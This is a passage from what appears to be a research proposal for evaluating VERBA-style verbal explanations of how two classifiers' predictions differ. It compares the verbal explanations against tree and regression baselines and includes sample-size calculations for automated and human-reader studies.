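|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | An instruction to repeat A's output | Whether the other methods are worth using |
| No description | Only the features and A's output | How much a reader can guess from general knowledge |
| Logistic regression | A formula that includes A's output | How well the alternative in VERBA's appendix works |
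| Small tree | A tree that can split on A's output | Whether rules work better than weights |
| Joint tree | The regions where A and B differ | Whether showing shared logic helps |
| Verbalization | A paragraph based on the sample | How well VERBA works |
| Verbalized tree | A paragraph based on the joint tree | Whether fitting first improves the text |

The joint tree would copy A's output except where it predicts a disagreement, and there it would use the output of B's surrogate. The researchers should limit the length of both the explanation and the tree, for example to 200 words and eight leaves, because a larger tree could do better simply by containing more information.

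VERBA's test sets are too small to tell these methods apart. Estimating accuracy on cases where the two models disagree to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires up to $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 \approx 384$ of them. If the models disagree 20% of the time, that means about 1,900 test cases. Large unlabelled datasets would be sufficient.

The researchers should also vary the number of cases that each method learns from. With 150 cases, as in VERBA, the two models would disagree on only about 30, so a tree could easily mistake chance for a pattern. A language model's general knowledge might help it avoid this mistake. With several thousand cases, the fitted models would probably have the advantage. The pairs should also include separately trained models, such as a neural network and a random forest, because their differences may be easier or harder to describe than those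 in VERBA's artificially altered pairs.

The main results would be accuracy on cases where the two models differ, accuracy on cases where they match, and the gain in overall accuracy over copying. A computer should apply the formula and the trees exactly, and a language model should also read and try to apply them. The difference between the two results would measure reading errors, which would otherwise lower only the paragraphs' scores.

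**Human readers.** People with and without training in data analysis would each receive one kind of explanation at random, and a control group would receive none. Each person would predict B's output for 20 differing and 20 matching cases, without knowing the proportions. With accuracies $a_{\text{diff}}$ and $a_{\text{match}}$ on these cases and a real disagreement rate of $d$, the overall accuracy to expect in practice is

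$$d\,a_{\text{diff}} + (1-d)\,a_{\text{match}}.$$

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study would need about 72 readers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven points. The researchers should also ask readers which model is stricter, and with whom, to catch descriptions that swap the two models.

If readers did as well with the regression or the small tree as with VERBA's paragraph, the distinction Doda and colleagues draw would matter little in practice for tabular data. If the verbalized tree did best among lay readers, the bank should fit a tree first and then ask for a description of it. In a similar experiment with text classifiers, a language model would have to propose concepts and score each text on them before anyone could fit a surrogate. Verbal methods probably have their largest advantage with text, since they can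 use a concept like sarcasm without anyone defining and scoring it first.
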